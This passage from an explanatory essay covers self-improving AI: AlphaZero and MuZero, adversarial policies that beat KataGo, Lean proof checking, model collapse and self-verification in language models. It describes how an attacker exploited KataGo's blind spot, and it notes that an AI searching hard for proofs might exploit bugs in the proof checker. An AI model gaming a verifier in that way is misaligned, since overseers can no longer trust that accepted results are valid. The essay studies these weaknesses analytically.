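π(a) is the share of the search's simulations that went to move a, p(a) is the network's probability for that move, and the sum runs over all moves. If the network valued a position at 0.8 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.8)², or 3.24, and the update lowers that value.

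AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. After about four hours, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. So it had improved against an independent opponent as well as by its own estimates.

AlphaZero's simulated games don't drift, because the program has the exact starting position and applies the rules without error. In the error formula, the initial error and e are both zero, so the error stays at zero for any multiplier L. The position after 200 simulated moves is exactly the one those moves would produce on a real board.

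The network's values, however, only approximate who will win. They could drift, since the search results that the network learns from depend partly on those values. The first term corrects them using the game's final result, however confident the network was. If the program had used its own evaluation instead, this term would only have trained the network to match its own evaluations. The search also uses exact results wherever it reaches the end of a game, which helps the network learn to judge late positions, and then the earlier positions that lead to them.

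### MuZero

A later DeepMind program, MuZero, searches without using the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020). One part of its network turns the current board into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A second part predicts the next hidden state from a hidden state and a move. A third part estimates the value and the move probabilities. MuZero's search is therefore a rollout in a learned world model, and it can include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game.

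MuZero trains its model by starting from a position in a game it has played and running the model through the next five moves of that game. It then compares the model's predictions with the search results from those moves and, in board games, with the game's outcome. The hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the board, so the model can ignore details that don't affect its predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. In Go, its learned model worked about as well as a perfect simulator, even when each search ran a hundred times longer than in training. On Atari video games, performance improved up to about 100 simulations per move but then fell slightly, presumably because the model was less accurate for those games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's models were poor at evaluating policies unlike the ones that had produced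 their training data, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy.

Two kinds of correction limit MuZero's errors. Every search starts from the real board, so errors in the hidden state cannot carry over from one move to the next. A separate program also enforces the real rules during training games. A learner therefore doesn't need an exact model of the game if the results it gets are exact.

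### The weakness in KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacking program won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked program based on KataGo in more than 90% of games.

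KataGo had exact rules and correct results in every training game, but it misjudged a kind of position that self-play had rarely or never produced. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so if it does not recognise a threat, neither side is likely to create that threat on purpose. The offline agents trained on DreamerV3's data had a similar problem, because nothing corrected their mistakes about places the data seldom covered. Searching further ahead helped KataGo only partly, and with 10 million simulations per move it still lost about 72% of games to the attacker.

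Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024):

- KataGo's developers had added hand-made positions containing such rings to its training. A newly trained attacker still won 91% of games.
- The researchers trained KataGo against a series of attackers, each designed to beat the latest version. The next attacker won 81%.
- They trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. An attacker won 78%.

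Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular patterns without learning the general idea.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. According to *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a small trusted program called the kernel checks proofs from untrusted sources. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already checked. An AI system can therefore find a proof by any means, including guesswork.

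The essay argues that chance and chaos in real systems prevent any agent from verifying its own actions with complete accuracy. However, they don't affect whether a proof is valid.

Checking also makes long chains of reasoning much more reliable. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and a model gets each step wrong with probability 0.01. By LeCun's formula, the chance of a flawless proof is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Now suppose the proof is divided into 100 intermediate results, or lemmas, of 100 steps each, and the kernel checks each one before the model goes on. An attempt at one lemma succeeds 37% of the time, so each lemma takes 2.7 attempts on average and the whole proof takes about 270 lemma attempts. The model still makes errors at the same rate, but the kernel stops them from carrying over to the next lemma. This assumes that the model already has the right lemmas and that its attempts are independent.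 Repeated attempts will not help if a lemma is beyond the model.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short formal version that looks right but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be discovered because no valid proof of the statement exists. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel would accept the proof and readers might take it for a proof of the intended theorem.

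Some statements take much longer to check than Fermat's. According to Xena, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib, Lean's expert-checked main library. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, the crucial definitions fill about 5,600 lines. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that a system from the AI company Axiom proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

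The kernel can also contain errors. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about whole numbers. The supposed disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

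A second, independent checker offers useful but incomplete protection. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release note for the fix, explains that an independent checker called nanoda did not share the bug. However, Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. An AI system that searches very hard for proofs a checker will accept might find such bugs too.

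### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, so a mistake in one result carried over into later ones, as it does in a rollout.

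About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that it covered more.

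In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the most important open problems in topology, with a proof written in Lean. The conjecture concerns two ways spaces can be the same. Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points one to one. They are smoothly the same if such a map and its inverse are also smooth, meaning roughly that they have no corners or infinitely steep slopes.

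GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to illustrate the difference between a topological match and a smooth one. The function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero, so y = x³ matches two number lines topologically but not smoothly. Another map, y = x, matches them in both senses. According to the conjecture, every smooth four-dimensional space that is topologically a sphere is also smoothly a sphere.

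A counterexample has to rule out every possible smooth match. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that is equal for any two spaces that are smoothly the same. The Lean proof constructs a space that is topologically a four-dimensional sphere and uses an invariant to show that it is not smoothly one. It calculates the invariant by counting monopoles, which are solutions to a set of equations from physics. According to a public build report cited by GeekRadar, Lean accepted the proof with no steps left unproved.

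The theorem's final statement is much easier to check than its proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) compared the statement with the standard conjecture. The statement negates a short definition adapted from Mathlib, and the proof-checking settings permit only three of Lean's standard axioms. The release contains 327,902 lines of Lean code, but a reader needs to understand only the statement and the definitions it uses to know what the model proved. Errors in the other definitions might make the proof fail, but they could not change what the theorem means.

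The formal theorem covers only one such space, called an exotic sphere, and none of the other claims in the six papers, such as that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. The papers also give a second argument for the main result. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, says that this argument did not yet have a Lean proof and invites people to help write one, with or without AI.

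The second route follows a research programme that Morrison helped develop, and uses tools that Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich defined in earlier papers. So the model had a large amount of outside input in the form of human mathematics, unlike AlphaZero, which started from only the rules of chess. Solving the problem still required no new observation or experiment.

### The data-processing inequality

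A theorem from information theory might seem to rule out such progress. The data-processing inequality concerns an unknown fact X, some data Y, and a result Z that someone computes from Y without any other access to X. It states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the plate easier to read, but it cannot add information about that particular plate. Similarly, a sealed AI system cannot learn anything about the outside world that its data and background knowledge did not already contain.

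This limits what a system can learn about unknown facts, but the rules of chess already determine which positions are winning under perfect play, and mathematical axioms determine which theorems follow from them. A learner that has the rules or axioms needs no more information to work these out, though doing so can take an enormous amount of computation.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show the difference with a simple search problem. A row of n digits contains a single 1, which is equally likely to be in any position, and the rest are 0. The whole row determines the position exactly, but the learner can inspect only b of the digits. The average information it obtains is

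log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

With 1,024 digits, the position of the 1 is worth 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose the learner inspects 512 of them. Half the time it finds the 1 and obtains all 10 bits. The other half of the time it rules out 512 positions and leaves 512, which are worth 9 bits, so it has obtained only 1. The average is 5.5 bits. Inspecting more digits increases it:

| Digits inspected | Average information obtained (bits) |
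|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 2.8 |
| 512 | 5.5 |
| 768 | 8.0 |
| 1,024 | 10 |

The row contains 10 bits about the position no matter how much of it the learner has inspected. Inspecting more digits makes more of those bits usable, just as AlphaZero's simulations make more of the consequences of the rules usable. But a learner with an unrelated row would get 0 bits about the right position, even after inspecting every digit.

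A mouse running in the dark cannot recover an accurate sense of direction by thinking, because its measurements of its own movement do not reveal the random errors they contain. The water-level models on the Texas coast had a similar problem when a surge depended on winds that they could not infer from their inputs. In both cases the missing information has to come from outside. Scientists often need both computation and observation, as Zenil and colleagues point out. They can calculate an unexpected consequence of a theory, but they need an experiment to find out whether it is true.

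### Is a built-in checker external?

Whether these cases refute the essay depends partly on what "external" means. Zenil and colleagues count a signal as external if it is independent of the model's current beliefs. They argue that self-play in chess or Go has an external signal in this sense, because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed whatever the program learns. Likewise, a proof checker rejects an invalid proof regardless of the model's beliefs. In both cases, this correction would continue even with almost no human-written material.

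On this view, the essay is right that improvement depends on external feedback, but this limits a system much less than the essay suggests. In chess and formal mathematics, a computer with no outside input can keep producing game results and checking proofs, so the amount of feedback depends mostly on processing time. The essay instead predicts that, with enough computing power, feedback will replace processing time as the bottleneck.

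The essay's phrase "input from the environment" suggests a narrower meaning, in which only information from outside the machine counts. A chess program's rules would then be internal once installed, and AlphaZero would have gone from random play to beating Stockfish with no external feedback. AlphaZero and mathematics would both be counterexamples to the essay's claim that the input needed per improvement can never reach zero.

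A defender of the narrow meaning could count the rules as input. AlphaZero received this fixed input at the start, so the amount per improvement shrank as improvements accumulated but never reached zero. This fits the essay's wording, but the essay says agents need feedback on their actions, and AlphaZero received the rules before it made any moves.

If the broader meaning of "external" covers anything that successfully corrects a learner, the essay's claim is true by definition. Zenil and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether the signal is independent of the model's beliefs, which researchers can establish before they know whether it helps. A system that improved without limit by relying only on its own beliefs would then refute the claim.

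Whichever definition is used, a sealed system can keep improving at tasks where its existing rules determine success, until it plays perfectly or runs out of computing power. KataGo's defeats show that such a system can also keep serious weaknesses in cases it never tries. It cannot discover facts about the world that its data do not imply.

Recursive self-improvement is harder to classify because it covers many tasks, some of which have no fixed rule for success. Zenil and colleagues regard this as the difficult case because a system that moves into new fields may also have to improve its evaluator. In an unfamiliar area of physics, for example, it would have to decide what to measure and which apparent patterns were artefacts of its instruments. Even in mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

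The podcast host Tom Reed expects AI research in an isolated data centre to run into this problem. Reed predicts a "Goodhart Singularity", in which the systems become very good at whatever the data centre can measure but do not rapidly become superintelligent in general. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

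## Models trained on their own output

Errors in a rollout affect later predictions but leave the model's parameters unchanged, so restarting the rollout removes them. Errors last longer in self-training, where a model produces text or images, a successor learns from them, and the successor's output trains the next model. Each round is called a generation, and a mistake learned in one generation can pass to all later ones. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Rare kinds of output usually disappear first, and after enough generations the output may look little like the original data.

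### How resampling reduces diversity

Collapse can happen even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose each new model learns from N random outputs of the previous model and reproduces their frequencies exactly. Let V be a model's diversity, the probability that two outputs drawn at random from it differ.

Choosing two outputs from the new model amounts to choosing two of the N samples, with repeats allowed. With probability 1/N, both choices land on the same sample, so the outputs are identical. Otherwise they are two independent outputs of the old model, which differ with probability V. On average, therefore,

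V(new) = (1 − 1/N) × V(old)

With N = 100, each generation keeps on average 99% of the previous generation's diversity, so about 37% is left after 100 generations. With N = 1,000, about 90% is left. Population geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population, where N is the number of copies of the gene.

An output that the model produces once in 200 times has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If it is absent, no later model produces it. If the sample size stays fixed, eventually only one output remains, and each output's chance of being that one equals its original frequency. Increasing the sample size every generation can prevent this. If it starts at 100 and doubles each time, about 98% of the diversity remains, no matter how many generations follow.

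### The 2024 experiments

The best-known study of collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). Besides sampling error, it identifies two sources of decline: a model too simple to represent its data, and a training procedure that fails to find the best fit.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The model then read each block of 64 tokens in that text and wrote the next 64, producing a synthetic dataset of the same size to train the next generation. Training on the real text had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token, so lower is better. When later generations trained only on synthetic text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation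 also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

The way the *Nature* experiment generated text may have made the decline worse. It used beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) explains that settings which favour likely output remove rare text from the next generation's training data.

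The experiment also discarded each generation's synthetic data after one use, whereas new text on the internet mostly adds to what is already there. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) compared the two situations by training small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each generation produced as many new stories as there were in the original dataset. Test error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all earlier stories and added the new ones.

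The accumulating models had more data and training steps, which could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only synthetic stories. The error still rose, though more slowly. The "real" stories in this experiment were also synthetic, but they came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were outside the chain of models.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated images of faces. The model's error still rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated.

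### Why accumulation limits the error

Linear regression, which fits a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent to data, shows why. Each generation fits a line to its data, then produces new points by adding fresh random noise to points on that line. Let c be the average squared error of the first model, which is trained only on real data.

If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds another c, and the error after n generations is n × c. If the batches accumulate, the older data still give the previous line, and the new batch scatters around that same line. Only the new batch's noise can move the fit. The batch makes up 1/n of the data, so it moves the line 1/n as far and adds c/n² to the average squared error. The total is

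c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) finds the same limit beyond linear regression. The table gives the error in multiples of c. The last column is approximate and assumes that each batch is large compared with the number of quantities the model has to estimate.

| Generation | Synthetic data replaced | All synthetic, but growing | Real and synthetic accumulate | Same amount of data, all real |
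|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.001 |

Even with replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, as drift did at L = 1, rather than exponentially. The first model is still the best in every column except the last. Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but the synthetic data do not improve the model.

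### Disagreements about what counts as collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that, in a regression setting, mixing in real data generally does not cure collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, adds that in theory a synthetic share of 0.1% can be enough to halt progress. *Strong Model Collapse* uses a different criterion from the earlier work, which is why their results seem to conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues examine whether the error grows without limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows, as it would with real data. For example, if 10% of the data points are too high by 1, the overall average is too high by 0.1. Adding more data with the same mix neither increases that error nor removes it.

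*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies several models that learn from one another's output. It also uses the stricter comparison, counting a case as collapse if the error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data.

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the generator had avoided collapse because the error had stopped increasing.

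Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to N samples from the previous generation's curve, the curve's width shrinks to zero while its expected distance from the original grows without limit. The proof is correct, but it can give the wrong impression of what goes wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the curve's centre wanders at random, not because rare values are lost. If the original curve has standard deviation σ, the centre's mean squared displacement grows by σ²/N per generation. With N = 100, the root-mean-square displacement reaches σ after 100 generations. The centre's movement is a random walk, like the drift in a mouse's sense of direction in the dark.

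Schaeffer and colleagues then asked how closely each study resembled the training of leading models, where companies add data and computing power and seldom discard old data. They concluded that developers can readily avoid catastrophic forms of collapse, but that the loss of rare material is a real danger. An overall score can hide such a loss. If rare material makes up 1% of a test, and the error on it starts at the average and then doubles, the total error rises by only 1%.

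*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines training in which a fixed share of each generation's data is fresh and real. In a simplified version of this set-up, a 10% real share gives an error multiplier of L = 0.9, so the total error levels off at ten times the error that one generation adds. In the paper's demonstration with a 10% share, the model's output gradually spread out, so drift does not always make output narrower.

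*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical assumptions about the models. The paper itself examines how synthetic labels can cause a selection step, run before the final model is fitted, to discard variables that matter.

### How much outside signal is enough?

In an early 2026 preprint, *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, Hector Zenil analyzed systems in which each generation's training data combines outside signal with the current model's output. He showed that an ideal learner converges to the truth if the share of outside signal never falls below some fixed minimum, and claimed that the model collapses if that share tends to zero. He argued that a fully autonomous singularity would therefore fail, because it would rely less and less on outside signal.

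A blog post presented the preprint as a proof that AI cannot improve itself. Web Directions criticised this as an example of a headline spreading without the assumptions behind it. The preprint had exempted systems with fixed rules and exact checkers, such as game-playing programs.

The claim was too strong even within its assumptions. In Zenil's preprint, the outside signal pulls the average of the model's outputs towards the truth, while training noise pushes it at random. Zenil argued that as the pull fades, only a random walk remains. But if the pull fades slowly enough, many small corrections can add up to a large one.

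The later version, by Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, withdraws the claim and gives a counterexample. Let P be the true distribution of outputs and Q_t the model's distribution in generation t. An ideal learner exactly reproduces the mixture it trains on:

Q_{t+1} = a_t × P + (1 − a_t) × Q_t

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q_{t+1} − P = (1 − a_t) × (Q_t − P)

Each generation therefore multiplies the error by 1 − a_t. After n generations, the fraction of the original error that remains is

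(1 − a_0) × (1 − a_1) × … × (1 − a_{n−1})

Since 1 − a is never greater than exp(−a), this product is at most exp(−(a_0 + a_1 + … + a_{n−1})). If the sum of the shares grows without limit, the error tends to zero, even if the shares do too. If the sum is finite and no single share is 100%, some of the error always remains.

With a_t = 1/(t+2), the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The remaining error is

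1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. With a_t = 1/(t+2)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. They add up to only about 0.64. Similar cancellation leaves (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which approaches one half.

| Generations | Error left, constant share of 10% | Error left, a_t = 1/(t+2) | Error left, a_t = 1/(t+2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 75% |
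| 10 | 35% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

If all generations use the same amount of data, the 1/(t+2) schedule uses 6.5 generations' worth of outside data over 1,000 generations, compared with 100 generations' worth at a constant 10%. This seems to support the drift essay's idea that the outside input needed per improvement can approach zero.

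However, the calculation assumes unlimited samples. With N_t samples in generation t, random sampling adds at most 1/N_t to the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Zenil and colleagues prove that the error still vanishes if the outside shares, a_t, add up to infinity and the average number of outside examples in generation t, N_t × a_t, grows without limit. In their counterexample, a_t = 1/(t+2) and N_t = (t+2)², so the outside share falls towards zero while the number of outside examples keeps rising. The first generation has about 2 outside examples out of 4, and the hundredth about 101 out of 10,201.

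If the number of outside examples per generation stays fixed, the error levels off instead. For example, if every generation trains on 1,000 examples, about 100 of them from outside, the formula gives a long-run squared error of about V/190, where V is the diversity of the true distribution. Training on 100 outside examples alone would give V/100. The synthetic examples help because they preserve some information from the outside examples that earlier generations used. Keeping all the earlier outside examples would reduce the error further.

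### Imitation has no direction

Moving closer to P improves a model only if P is a good target, and a model trained only on its own output has no P to approach. Zenil and colleagues therefore make a more basic point about self-training.

Language-model training usually looks for the distribution Q that minimises the average of −log Q(x) over the training examples x. If the current model Q_t supplies unlimited examples, this average equals

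H(Q_t) + KL(Q_t ‖ Q)

The first term, the entropy of the current model, measures how unpredictable the model's output is and does not depend on Q. The second measures how much Q differs from Q_t and is zero only if they are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of the current model, so perfect self-imitation causes neither collapse nor improvement.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer otherwise. A model that imitates it perfectly also scores 60%. If each new model is trained on a fixed number of answers sampled from the previous one, the score changes randomly from model to model until every answer is the same. That answer has a 60% chance of being right, so the average score over many such chains of models stays at 60%.

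If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, an outside checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones will accept 54 right and 12 wrong on average. A model that learns from the accepted answers then scores about 82%, and after another round about 93%. Even an unreliable checker can therefore move a model toward right answers, and more imitation cannot replace it. If the model checks its own answers, the result depends on whether its judgements are better than its answers.

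A model that imitates its own output imperfectly can improve to a limited extent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite work in which a simple model was repeatedly retrained on its own predictions, without added noise. Retraining at first reduced overfitting (fitting the noise in the data), but after enough rounds the predictions shrank to zero. The identity result also does not apply to sealed systems that do more than imitate, such as AlphaZero.

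### An experiment with hidden rules

Zenil and colleagues compared self-training with outside correction on 48 small puzzles. In each, a hidden rule produced a sequence of zeros and ones, for example by repeating a pattern. The learner saw eight digits and looked for rules that fitted them. It then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 cycles. The digits came from one of three sources:

- In self-training, the learner's current rule supplied the digit.
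- With random verification, the true sequence supplied a digit from a random position that was still unknown.
- With guided verification, the true sequence supplied the digit about which the leading candidate rules disagreed most.

The researchers then tested the learner's predictions on 64 digits of the true sequence. Cases in which the learner never found the rule count as 15 cycles in the last column.

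| Source of new digits | Accuracy on the true sequence | Exact rule found | Average cycles to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 0.538 | 2.1% | 14.69 |
| Random verification | 0.990 | 87.5% | 7.25 |
| Guided verification | 1.000 | 100% | 5.04 |

All three learners fit the evidence they had accepted perfectly. In self-training, this fit was little sign that the learner was correct, because its own rule had produced the new evidence. A system that judged its progress by internal consistency would not have detected the problem.

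The large gap in accuracy is unsurprising because the verified learners received 14 more true digits than the self-training learner. Picking one rule out of the benchmark's 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits, and 22 true digits can supply up to 22 bits. The experiment also used rules without randomness, outside digits that were never wrong, and no large language model. The "verifier" supplied new data instead of judging the learner's answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about training with a checker that scores outputs.

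Guided verification needed about 30% fewer outside digits than random verification to find the rule, with one digit used per cycle. In a separate test, the learner had a fixed set of 16 observed digits and searched through longer and longer rules. Averaging the predictions of all the rules that fitted those digits gave an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.544 for a small neural network trained to predict the next digit. More computation can therefore replace some observation if the learner can search the right kind of rule.

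### Filtered, mixed and scored data

Training at AI companies is very different from repeatedly replacing a dataset with a model's unfiltered output. Meta's training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and human text from before the spread of chatbots remains available. Developers also filter synthetic data, for instance by keeping only programs that pass tests. People often select or correct AI-written text before publishing it.

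Each of these choices can bring in information that does not depend on the model's beliefs, even if a model wrote every word. The share of human-written text is therefore a poor estimate of a_t, and training on mostly synthetic data need not lead to collapse. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites a 2025 result that verifying synthetic data well enough can mitigate collapse. Chen and colleagues surveyed self-improvement research and found that systems improve more when the checking signal is stronger, with formal verifiers the strongest and a model's unaided self-assessment the weakest.

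A filter that selects for typical text can also worsen collapse, because it systematically removes rare material. Larger samples reduce random loss but not this systematic loss. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 study in which biased selection accelerated collapse.

Developers may not know how much synthetic text their data contain. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies described how collapse unfolds but gave no way to tell whether an unlabelled dataset was contaminated. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in AI output, help only if the system that generated the text added them. Restarting each generation from the same base model stops errors from accumulating in the parameters, but errors can still pass to the next generation through the training data. *SIGMA* (2026) separates these two routes in its experiments on language models.

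Xie and Hu recommend watching for less varied phrasing and worse performance on rare subjects, two problems that tend to appear early. Once they appear, filtering the model's new output may not be enough, because a filter can only select from what the model still produces. Developers need the original text or another outside source to restore a rare fact that the model has lost.

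## Language models trained on answers they mark themselves

A model gains nothing by imitating all its own answers, but it can improve if an outside checker selects the ones it learns from. Many researchers have tried to replace that checker with the model itself, because human-written answers are expensive and the hardest problems may have no known answers.

### The generation-verification gap

What a model can gain this way depends on how well it tells its right answers from its wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

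gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. When it reviews them, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which leaves 48 right and 24 wrong. The accepted answers are 67% correct, compared with 60% originally, so the gap is about 7 points, and a model that learns to reproduce the accepted answers gains those 7 points. The review helps even though it accepts most of the wrong answers, because it accepts right answers at a higher rate. If it accepted both at the same rate, the gap would be zero and the model would gain nothing.

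Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, taking 128 answers to each question. On school mathematics, the larger models usually became more accurate by selecting among their own answers. The smallest did not gain under nearly every method of review, even though they got some questions right. On trivia questions, the gain was below 1 point at every size, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models benefited. One 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of a set of small puzzles, and selecting among its own answers added 17 points.

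The gap also shrinks with self-training. On a set of school mathematics problems, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Meanwhile, the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell. The models may have failed to recognise rare correct answers and so learned to stop producing them, much as rare material disappears in model collapse. Part of the first round's improvement came from two models that had only learned to put their answers in the required format, not to reason better.

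In a separate test, Song and colleagues kept the judging model fixed and varied the model that wrote the answers. The gap was smaller for stronger answering models, whose mistakes are harder to spot. So as a model improves, it also has to get better at judging answers, or its gains will shrink.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model can improve by marking its own answers because the useful knowledge is already in the model but is hard to extract. They use the term sharpening for training that moves probability onto the answers the model already rates highest. Their argument addresses an apparent conflict with the data-processing inequality, which might seem to rule out any gain because the model receives no new information.

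In the simplest version, the model rates each whole answer by the probability it gives that answer. A model that writes one token at a time can miss its own most probable answer. Suppose an answer can begin with A (probability 60%) or B (40%). The most likely continuation after A has a probability of 50%, so that whole answer has a probability of 30%. The most likely continuation after B has a probability of 90%, which gives 36%. If the model picks the most likely token at each step, it starts with A and misses the 36% answer. The model can easily calculate the probability of any one answer, but there are far too many possible long answers to compare them all.

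Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question from a model and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat picking the most likely token at each step. Training on the selected answers also improved the models they tried it on, so those models got some of the benefit without needing 50 answers per question.

The gain comes from computation, as it did in AlphaZero's search. But a model can learn a good answer only if it sometimes produces that answer or the training deliberately explores unlikely ones. Once the model always gives the answer it rates highest, further training on its ratings can't improve it, even if that answer is wrong.

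### Majority votes

A common way to rate answers is to ask the model the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Suppose a model gets question A right 60% of the time and question B right 30% of the time, and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. With enough votes, the majority is right on A and wrong on B. Now suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer:

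| Round | Right on A | Right on B | Average accuracy | Average agreement with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 45% | 65% |
| 1 | 75% | 18% | 46% | 79% |
| 2 | 86% | 10% | 48% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% | 49% | 94% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Average accuracy rises because the model gains more on question A than it loses on question B. It cannot exceed 50%, the accuracy of the original vote. On question B, the odds against the right answer double every round, so the error does grow exponentially, as the drift essay claims, until the model gives the wrong answer nearly every time.

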